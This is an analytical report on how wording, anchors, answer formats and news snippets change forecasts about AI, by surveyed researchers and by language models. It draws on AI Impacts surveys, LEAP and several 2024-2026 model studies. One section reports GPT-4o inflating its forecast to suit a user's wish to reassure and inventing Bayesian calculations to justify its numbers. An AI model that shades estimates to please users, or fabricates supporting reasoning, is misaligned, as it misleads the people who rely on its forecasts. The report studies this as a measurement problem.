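The AI Digest survey shows that accuracy on some questions about AI can transfer poorly to others, even within a single year. Its respondents were nearly right about two of the five benchmarks, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI found that many had correctly doubted that models would invent new threats but had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. A correct forecast of a model's test score doesn't establish what people will be able to do with the model. A forecast of catastrophe must also cover later steps, such as how governments respond and whether safeguards hold, and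 each step is conditional on the earlier ones. According to Alexander, models tested about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

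## How much does the wording change forecasts about AI?

The wording of a question can greatly change people's forecasts about AI. There is far less evidence about language models, so surveys of people are a sensible place to start. They provide questions to ask the models and effect sizes to compare against, and their published results are probably in the models' training data.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from one round to the next. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They expected wording to matter, so they gave different versions of many questions to random groups of respondents. If two large random groups give clearly different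 answers, the difference between the versions is the likely cause.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers got a "fixed-probabilities" version, which asked in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a "fixed-years" version, which asked for the probability of HLMI within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years could answer "20 years" to the 50% question in the first version, or "50%" to the 20-year question in the second.

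In the fixed-probabilities group, HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years. In the fixed-years group it took 34. (These figures are not medians of the researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average crossed 50%.)

We can convert this gap into log-odds by assuming, crudely, that HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. An event with a 50% chance of happening within 34 years then has a 29% chance of happening within 17. The two groups would therefore have given 50% and 29% for the same 17 years, a difference of 0.88 in log-odds. FutureSearch and Preseen differed by slightly less on the treaty with China.

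This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because both versions ask about the same curve. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch, and somebody with the raw answers could eventually score both versions to find out which is more accurate. They would have to include the tasks that AI had not yet mastered, because scoring only the successes would favour whichever version gave earlier dates.

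### All tasks or all occupations

The survey also asked a separate group when all occupations would be fully automatable. The definition again required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, and both groups were supposed to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but gave full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116.

Forecasts of when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were more than sixty years apart in all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause, but they list several differences between the questions.

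One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question told researchers to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Suppose the two questions were about the same event, and a disruption would rule it out by 2047. Researchers would then need to see a 70% chance of disruption to lower the forecast from 50% to 15%.

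The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date for the whole set. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers), which is surprising now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Some researchers may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction, or may have thought more about physical work when they read "occupations".

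So the gap may combine a framing effect, a real difference in assumptions and some misreading. Separating them would require an experiment that changed one feature at a time.

The 69-year gap also makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. On the straight line above, the probability of full automation rises by only half a percentage point a year, so a researcher who raises their probability by five points moves the date ten years earlier. The same change moves the HLMI date only two and a half years earlier, because its line is steeper. This may help explain why the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and the date for HLMI 13 years earlier, while dates for 32 specific tasks moved by only one year on average. Comparing probabilities for the same year is safer. For 2047, the probability is 50% for HLMI and roughly 15% for full automation, a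 difference of 1.7 in log-odds, which is still about twice the effect of asking for dates instead of probabilities.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, favours pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which would give a date between the two. Adamczewski also found that the results depend heavily on whether the analyst averages people's probabilities or takes the median. If three researchers give 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the median is 10%. Anyone who combines several runs of a language model faces the same choice.

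Most people who cite the 2023 survey will see only one of the two dates, and the earlier one, for tasks, makes a better headline. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A model trained on news coverage may therefore have seen the forecast for tasks far more often than the one for occupations.

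### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Researchers' estimates of catastrophe have changed less with the wording, at least when the answer is a percentage. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey had four versions of a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also reports a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, although another team had obtained 2% with a similar question.

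The median was 10% in the version that asked about extinction, or equally severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% in the version that asked about the same outcome from any AI-related cause. Inability to control AI is only one of those causes, so it can't be the more likely of the two, and no evidence about AI could justify the difference of 0.75 in log-odds. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

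The answer format can have a far greater effect. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates by 912 college graduates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median risk was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents gave the risk in the form "1 in X", and the medians were 1 in 15 million from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI.

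The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. In log-odds, the shifts are 13.6 and 13.3. To justify the larger shift, evidence would have to be about 790,000 times more likely if humanity were heading for survival than if it were heading for extinction. The graduates had received only a new answer format and a list of examples, not evidence that strong.

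The examples make the result hard to interpret. The follow-up survey listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). These numbers may have anchored the answers. Percentages may also have pulled the original answers upwards, because people rarely use them for events rarer than 1 in 100. Someone who considers extinction practically impossible may write "1%" and feel that this is very low. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. A better test would use four groups, asking two for percentages and two for odds, and showing examples of rare events to one group in each pair.

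The institute's comparison also covered only the public. In its original tournament, experts and superforecasters answered in percentages, giving AI-caused extinction median probabilities of 3% and 0.38% respectively. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, suggested that the format would affect these groups less because experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a far weaker effect on these groups would matter. If the experts' estimate fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, it would drop from 3% to 0.005%.

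### A probability or a share of votes

Even forecasting specialists can lose track of a question's exact meaning. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for AI at the end of 2030. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

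The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the experts were forecasting a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share for "rapid" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, but the most likely share is 10%, because progress probably won't be rapid. The expert could reasonably give either answer, depending on how the institute scores it, and neither is the expert's 20% probability of rapid progress.

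At least one respondent admitted to answering the simpler question about probability. Others probably did the same, since the scenarios took up more than three pages. After critics pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results. The corrected text says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This accurately describes the question the institute asked, but it can't show how each respondent understood it.

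The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, since anybody can count them and score the forecasts, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A survey could ask first for the probability of each scenario and then for the vote, which would give a direct forecast of the scenarios as well as one that is easy to score.

Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers. There was no "none of these" option, so respondents who expected less progress had to choose "slow". Calling this scenario slow could also make that much progress seem like the least to expect. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" covered worlds with even less progress, and that some people thought the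 slow scenario had already come true.

Events have since weakened one part of this objection. In the slow scenario, AI also rarely finds new solutions to hard problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's solution of Navier–Stokes in September 2026 already went well beyond that. The scenario therefore underestimated progress in mathematics, whether or not it is right about dishwashers. The objection to offering a list of scenarios still stands, because the list can shift forecasts towards the scenarios listed, whether these are too ambitious or too cautious.

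### Forecasts of different AGIs

Some of the largest disagreements about AGI are partly about what the term means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming that this happens by 2100. In November 2026, according to Digg, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. He uses this term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

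| What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Digest survey, about the start of 2025 | Half of respondents expected it by 2030 |
| The same | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | Median 2047 |
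| The same | Experts, April and May 2026 | Median 2050 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

Legg gave a probability and the panel gave a date, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. If the event is equally likely in any year until it happens, a median of 2050 implies a chance of about 5% before 2028. The odds for Legg's 65% are about 35 times as high. But an expert could believe both numbers, because Legg's definition requires typical human ability, while the panel's requires performance better than that of nine in ten professionals.

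The word "every" makes the panel's definition especially hard to satisfy, because a single remaining occupation delays the date. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of mastering each of ten occupations by 2035. If these chances were independent, it would have only an 11% chance of mastering all ten. They are far from independent, since better models help in many occupations at once, but the chance of mastering all ten would still be lower than 80% unless mastering any one by 2035 guaranteed mastering the others by then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI as AI that can do *most* economically valuable work, which could happen much earlier.

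The panel's date is also conditional on the event happening this century. If an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of that, a median of 2050 means a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%.

The table can't show how much of the gap comes from the definitions, because different people answered. AI Digest survey respondents and AI researchers forecast HLMI under the same definition, yet their dates were 17 years apart. The two surveys were separated by about a year of AI progress, but their respondents were also very different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three quarters of the AI Digest group gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Even among the researchers in the 2023 survey, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A survey could measure the effect of the definitions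 directly by asking the same people to forecast under both, or by randomly assigning each person one definition.

### Sixteen models and one prompt

The same problem affects the best-known set of AGI forecasts by language models. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 leading models of July 2024 for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The median answer was 12.5%. The answers ranged from 3% for Reka-Core to 47.6% for GPT-4o, a 29-fold difference in odds, or 3.4 in log-odds.

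Every model received the same prompt, so the range reflects differences between models and random variation in their answers, not premise sensitivity. But switching models can change a forecast by more than most of the wording effects above, so an experiment that used one wording on GPT-4o and another on Reka-Core would provide almost no evidence about the effect of wording.

The prompt defined AGI as AI that can learn and reason about many kinds of task roughly as well as people do, and it listed conditions for counting AGI as achieved. One condition involved an AI system winning a journalism prize. This makes the forecast depend partly on institutions, because a prize committee could refuse to consider work by machines however good it was. The forecast probability should therefore be lower if a model applies the condition literally than if it uses only the definition.

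Davide and colleagues write that the median of 12.5% closely matches the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, and regard this as a sign that models are relevant to forecasts of this kind. But the survey's 10% was for HLMI by 2027, while the prompt asked about 2030. A straight line between the survey's 10% for 2027 and its 50% for 2047 gives 16% for 2030. HLMI also requires machines to outperform people at every task, while the prompt asked only for comparable ability, so researchers who gave HLMI a 16% chance should have given the easier event a higher one.

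The choice of survey question matters even more. The same researchers put the chance that all occupations would be automated by 2037 at only 10%. If Davide and colleagues had compared the models' forecasts with the answers to that question, the models would have looked much more optimistic than the experts.

A close match wouldn't show that the models had reasoned their way to a sensible number, because they could have recalled it even if the prompt contained no expert figures. AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey six months before the study selected its models, and those of its 2022 survey well before that. One of the 16 models, pplx-70b-online, could also search the web. The 2022 survey put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 11% by 2030. The models' median is closer to this than to the newer survey's 16%, as we would expect if they were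 mostly repeating older material. But their answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, so this could easily be a coincidence.

A researcher could test whether a model is recalling survey results by asking for forecasts under several definitions, some from famous surveys and some newly written. Suppose the model gave about 2047 for all tasks and about 2116 for all occupations. If its dates for two new questions that differed in the same way were close to each other, it would probably be repeating the surveys. If the new questions also produced a gap, the model would be responding to the distinction itself.

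The study also had the models grade one another's forecasts. Their grades agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement). This shows that the models applied similar standards, but the forecasts could still be wrong, since models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. Davide and colleagues then searched for ways of weighting the models that would bring their combined forecast closer to the experts'. This approach treats the experts' survey answers as correct, even though those answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

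### Four audiences for one forecast

A small informal experiment in 2025 did change the premises and keep the model the same. The experimenter asked GPT-4o for the probability that AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) would be solved before 2040. The prompt told it to write out its reasoning and end with a probability between 0% and 100%. It also described the audience as one of the following:

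- a researcher
- a researcher whom the user was trying to reassure
- a policy-maker
- a policy-maker whom the user was trying to reassure

GPT-4o answered each version eight times, in separate conversations. The wish to reassure raised its estimates by nearly 30% (apparently percentage points) for both researchers and policy-makers, and the audience itself made no significant difference. A rise from 35% to 65%, for example, would be an increase of 1.2 in log-odds.

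The user's wish to reassure somebody has almost no bearing on whether alignment will be solved, so an honest forecast should have stayed the same. But GPT-4o may have treated the prompt as a request for a reassuring number and supplied one, so the result doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden bias in how it judges probabilities. The cause makes little difference to someone who uses the number. An official who asks a model to draft a calming briefing for a minister that includes a risk estimate may get an estimate chosen to be calming.

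When the experimenter repeated the question within the same conversation, the estimates gradually fell if the prompt mentioned reassurance and rose if it didn't. GPT-4o may have treated the repetition as a sign that the user was unhappy with the previous answer. In the researcher version of the prompt that didn't mention reassurance, its answers began to include invented Bayesian calculations to support the numbers. So a user can't rely on written reasoning to show that a forecast is sound, because the model may adapt the reasoning to the audience too.

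This is weak evidence about language models in general. It covers one model and one question, and "solved" had no definition, so GPT-4o could have interpreted it differently from one run to the next. Eight runs per version are enough to detect a shift of 30 points but not a small one. If answers to an identical prompt have a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of five points, so an effect below about ten points would be hard to distinguish from noise. The two professions could therefore still have a modest effect.

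### Experiments that are still missing

Both tests used models several generations older than the ones that now match professional forecasters, and nobody appears to have repeated either test on a 2026 model. Better forecasting may have made the effects smaller, because a system that reads 200 sources before it answers has more information to use than the phrasing of the question. But sources help least with questions that have no base rate, such as the risk of extinction, and people's answers to those questions changed most with the wording.

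The public's 750,000-fold shift is the most important result to test on models. An experimenter could ask a current model for the probability of an AI catastrophe as a percentage and as "1 in X", with and without a list of rare events, in separate conversations. Models can easily convert 5% into 1 in 20, so they might be far more consistent than people are. Or they might be just as inconsistent, because they associate percentages with text about AI risk and one-in-a-million odds with text about lightning and lotteries. No published experiment seems to have settled this.

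The same is true of the two survey formats for dates. This gap matters because people use both formats when they ask models about AI. Forecasting tournaments mostly ask for the probability of an event by a fixed date, while discussions of AGI often ask for the year in which it becomes more likely than not. If models share the researchers' tendency, a user who asks for a year will get an earlier forecast for AGI than a user who asks for a probability, and they may attribute the difference to the models they used.

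A possible bias in favour of AI is harder to test for. A company's model might overrate its own industry's products or understate their dangers, which would skew its forecasts of AI whatever the wording. A test would need questions that have since resolved, so that a researcher could check whether the model was more overoptimistic about AI than about other technologies, such as batteries or vaccines. Comparing the forecasts alone wouldn't be enough, since AI may really be progressing faster. The bias could also make predicted dates for new capabilities too early and probabilities of catastrophe too low. Because these errors run in opposite directions, an average over all questions about AI could hide both.

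## How strongly do suggested numbers and rewording move models' estimates?

A number mentioned in a prompt can leave a model's estimate unchanged or almost completely replace it. The effect seems to depend most on how much information the model already has about the question. Rewording a question usually changes a model's average accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it can reverse many individual answers. Most of these results come from factual questions, grading tasks and choices between options. In only two of the studies below did models estimate probabilities of real future events, and neither study focused on AI.

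### The anchoring index

Researchers measure the pull of a suggested number by asking the same question after a high anchor and after a low one:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model first has to say whether the probability of a US-China treaty is higher or lower than 60%, and then estimates it at 20%. In a separate conversation, the first question mentions 10% instead, and the model estimates 10%. The index is (20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.2. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

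In this example, the higher anchor doubled the stated risk even though the index was only 0.2. The index also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the two estimates are 0.81 apart and the anchors are 2.60 apart, so the index is 0.31. An index measured on trivia is therefore only a rough guide to how much an anchor would move an estimate of a small probability.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 SynAnchors questions they wrote. Sixty of the questions have two steps, such as saying whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500 (the anchor) and then estimating the number. All but one of the models answered every question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and an anchoring index compares the two medians. The index averaged 0.62 for the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, 0.34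 for GPT-4o, and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6 in such experiments.

The other 40 questions begin with an irrelevant number. For example, a model might read that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then estimate the weight of a pelican. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the answers changed by more than 20% on average and the change was statistically significant. By this standard, the irrelevant numbers affected 68% of the questions for Llama-3.2-1B, 15% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5% for Qwen3-235B, another reasoning model.

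The two reasoning models were far more vulnerable to the two-step questions, about a third of which showed a clear effect. This may be partly sensible, because the number in a question can be informative in a way that a number from a slot machine is not. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably thinks 2,500 is plausible, so the question leaks information in the way Sher and McKenzie describe.

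*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) uses 62 questions that are closer to forecasting. They ask for predictions of quantities, not probabilities, and the events had already happened when the models answered. GPT-4's anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people. When the prompt attributed the suggested number to an expert, the models almost copied it.

### Do stronger models anchor less?

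In SynAnchors, the large models and the reasoning models had the lowest anchoring indexes, but in Lou and Sun's experiments, stronger models looked more consistently anchored than weaker ones. Both results could be right, because a test's outcome depends on which answers the models know, how the researchers treat random variation, and what source the prompt gives for the anchor.

Whether a model knows the answer can greatly change how far an anchor moves its estimate. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on general knowledge and on invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model gave estimates close to the anchor itself. That is hard to call a mistake, because the anchor was the only information available about a quantity that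 doesn't exist. People differ from this model mainly when they partly know the answer, because they are still substantially anchored.

A stronger model could therefore score better just by knowing more. Suppose two models have an index of 0 when they know the answer and 0.9 when they don't. If one knows 70% of the answers and the other 40%, their average indexes will be 0.27 and 0.54, although neither is better at ignoring an anchor. Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions whose answers the models didn't know, but a stronger model could still have had a better idea of the right range.

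A model's confidence may affect how far a suggested number moves its estimate more than its knowledge does. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confident models resist anchors even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain vulnerable even when their estimates are accurate. So a model that ignores a suggested number isn't necessarily well informed. They also found that high anchors move estimates more than low ones. If this also holds for probabilities, a prompt that mentions one high and one low estimate of AI risk could still raise the forecast.

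Random variation can make weak models look more anchored than they are. Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index, so a model whose median moved away from the anchors by chance still got a positive score. Their measure for the slot-machine questions has a similar problem. It averages the size of the gap between answers given with and without the anchor, and there would be a gap even if the anchor had no effect, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The significance test removes many of these chance differences from the counts of anchored questions, but not from the averages.

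The ranking of models can also change with the unit of measurement. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded pieces of work after seeing a record that included an earlier score, and seven of them gave lower grades as a result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the stronger models in the group, had the largest shift in points. Relative to the spread of the grades, the largest shifts belonged to Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1. (The record contained more than a number, so the shift isn't purely an effect of the earlier score.)

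The stated source of the anchor matters because a good forecaster should give weight to a reliable source. A stronger model that gives more weight to an expert's number gets a higher index, but may be reasoning better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) mainly examines what happens when a model gives several estimates at once, but it also tests whether models respond to the source of a number. For each of 50 questions, the prompt gives a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, and attributes it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. The difference between the two indexes measures how well the model distinguishes the sources. A model with an index of 0.05 for the random number and 0.6 for the reference source distinguishes them well, while a model with 0.3 for both does not, even though its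 average index is lower.

It is still unclear how strongly an anchor would move a current model's forecast about AI. Nobody knows when machines will outperform people at every task, so a model has no known answer to recall that would limit the anchor's effect. But a model has a great deal of evidence about AI to draw on, which it lacks for an invented quantity, so an anchoring index near 1 would be surprising.

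### What happens when models see the crowd's forecast?

In real forecasting, a number in the prompt is often someone else's forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) compared 12 language models with 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament. The models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from the human crowd's, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

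In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts, saw the human crowd's median, and then revised their forecasts. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging their original forecasts with the human median produced even more accurate forecasts.

The models were therefore right to move, and the question is whether they moved by the right amount. Suppose a model always covers a fraction w of the distance between its own forecast and the crowd's. Let M and H be the Brier scores of the model and the crowd, and D the average squared gap between their forecasts. The revised forecasts then have a Brier score of

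(1 − w)M + wH − w(1 − w)D

The last term is the benefit of combining forecasts whose errors partly cancel. The table gives an invented example in which the model scores 0.20, the crowd scores 0.15, and D is 0.10.

| How far the model moves towards the crowd | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.200 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.169 |
| Halfway (the simple average) | 0.150 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.144 |
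| All the way | 0.150 |

A model that moved a quarter of the way toward the suggested number would improve its score by 16% but still score worse than the simple average, much as GPT-4 and Claude 2 did. In this example, the model gives the suggested number too little weight, the opposite of what people usually mean by anchoring. The real models may instead have moved about the right distance on average but furthest on the wrong questions. Either way, the ideal index for a useful number is above zero, and in this example it is 0.75.

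The result also suggests hiding the crowd's forecast from the model and combining the two afterwards. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), crowds of models benefit from members whose errors are weakly correlated. If all twelve models are given the same human median, they are likely to share more of the human crowd's errors. However, GPT-4 and Claude 2 are very old, and a newer model may be better at deciding when to give the crowd's forecast more weight than its own.

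### How does added news change a forecast?

News articles are premises too, and a forecaster should normally use them. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. The models answered each question yes or no and stated their confidence, once without outside information and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question's creation date. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

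| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

News improved forecasts in finance and sports but worsened them in technology and entertainment, so overall it made almost no difference. GPT-5 was the only model that improved, from 63% to 66%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so luck could explain much of the variation. The technology questions are the closest to AI, but they also cover software, phones and the business of technology companies.

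Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning to see why news turned some right answers into wrong ones. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model correctly said no, with an estimate of 0.34. After reading headlines about record highs, it said yes, with 0.54. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, meaning too much weight on recent events. On another question, a model was at first confident that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. It then treated a rumour as policy, switching to yes after reading that such tariffs were "likely".

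One error involved MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. A model was asked whether MATS applications would open in March and correctly answered yes. The news search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model confused the two and changed its answer to no.

These examples show how errors can happen, but not how often. In all of them, news made the answer worse, while in finance, for instance, news corrected more answers than it spoiled. The S&P example may not be an error, since a 54% forecast should turn out wrong almost half the time. The tariff and MATS cases are more convincing because a reader can identify the faulty step without relying on the outcome.

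The study's Brier scores are also hard to interpret. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model answers yes only when it gives the event at least a 50% chance, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the highest possible average with 88% correct is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, which is below the reported score. GPT-4.1 probably sometimes gave its confidence in its answer, while the scoring treated the number as the probability of yes. A confident, correct no would then be scored like a confident, wrong yes. The word "confidence" in the prompt may have distorted the scores more than the news did.

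### Equivalent rewordings

Rewording questions can change which ones a model gets right, even when its average accuracy changes little. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They used settings that minimise random variation, and had two models check that the wordings had the same meaning. Accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 percentage points. But on up to 23% of questions, a model was right on the original wording and wrong on most of the rewordings, or the reverse. For some models, results conflicted among the wordings on up to 47% of questions.

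Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the original questions, so changes of meaning can explain only a small part of the effect of rewording. None of the questions asked for forecasts. Forecasts could have the same problem without anybody noticing, because the Brier score changes little when a forecast shifts moderately.

Negation causes much larger failures. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions that models had answered correctly. A model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Among the newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in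 it, whereas confidence seems to protect against anchors.

A forecaster that overlooked a negation would give 10% both to two countries signing a treaty and to their not signing it. The second probability should be 90%, so the error is 4.4 in log-odds. This error is probably much rarer in forecasting than the 37% to 71% suggests. People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model may assume that the question contains a mistake. It has less reason to assume this when asked whether two countries will fail to sign a treaty, which is an ordinary question.

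In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used more natural negations, asking 14 models to judge texts under opposite framings, such as whether a response was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. On average, GPT-5 contradicted itself by answering yes to both or no to both in about 6% of cases, and Llama 3.2 1B did so in 66%. The best models are fairly consistent, though 6% is a lot for a task with only two possible answers.

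Models also struggle with words that express probability. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models simple questions about "probably", "might" and "must", such as whether someone who is probably going to be at a party might be there. Most models leaned towards yes or towards no whatever the logic required. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions where yes was correct or on questions where no was correct, whichever was lower, and only 9 of the 29 beat random guessing. Rewording a negation, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. These questions test inference, not forecasting, but long-range forecasts rely on such inferences when they combine several uncertain steps.

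*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models on two versions of a voting dilemma. Everyone who chooses option A survives, while those who choose B die unless about half of all voters choose B. One version describes what will happen to "you" and the other what will happen to everyone. Models chose B 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second, a large difference that is not necessarily an error.

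Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, but the wording can change which choice is best. The best choice depends on what the other voters will do, and they have presumably read the same wording. If a description that emphasises everyone's survival leads more people to choose B, choosing B becomes safer. The wording can't change the right answer to a treaty forecast in this way, because the two governments won't see the prompt.

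### A model whose choices stay the same while its probabilities move

A model can keep giving the same answer while the probabilities behind it change substantially. The clearest case is Jev, a model that doesn't write text but returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev in September and October 2026 for *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*

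One task was the classic choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of gains or losses. In the original human experiment, the share choosing the sure option fell from 72% under gains to 22% under losses. For Jev, it fell only from 100% to 97%. The probability Jev assigned to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points, from roughly 5% to 39% (2.5 in log-odds), but it was still below half, so Jev usually still chose the sure option.

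The effect reversed in a new scenario with the same structure. All 1,000 responses chose the sure option, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, from roughly 31% to 21%. A user who corrected for the first effect would have made the second one worse.

These numbers measure how strongly Jev favours one option over another. They aren't probabilities of future events, so no later outcome could show that 39% was too high. Forecasters can still learn from the experiment, because a test that records only a model's yes-or-no answers could miss a large shift in its probabilities.

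Jev was also slightly sensitive to an irrelevant number. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it the total of two dice before it chose a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Raising the total from 3 to 9 lengthened the average sentence by 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 months in an experiment with legal professionals. If we treat the dice totals as months, the anchoring indexes are 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the professionals. Jev could only choose between 3 and 9 months, though, which limited how far an anchor could move its answer.

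### Possible causes

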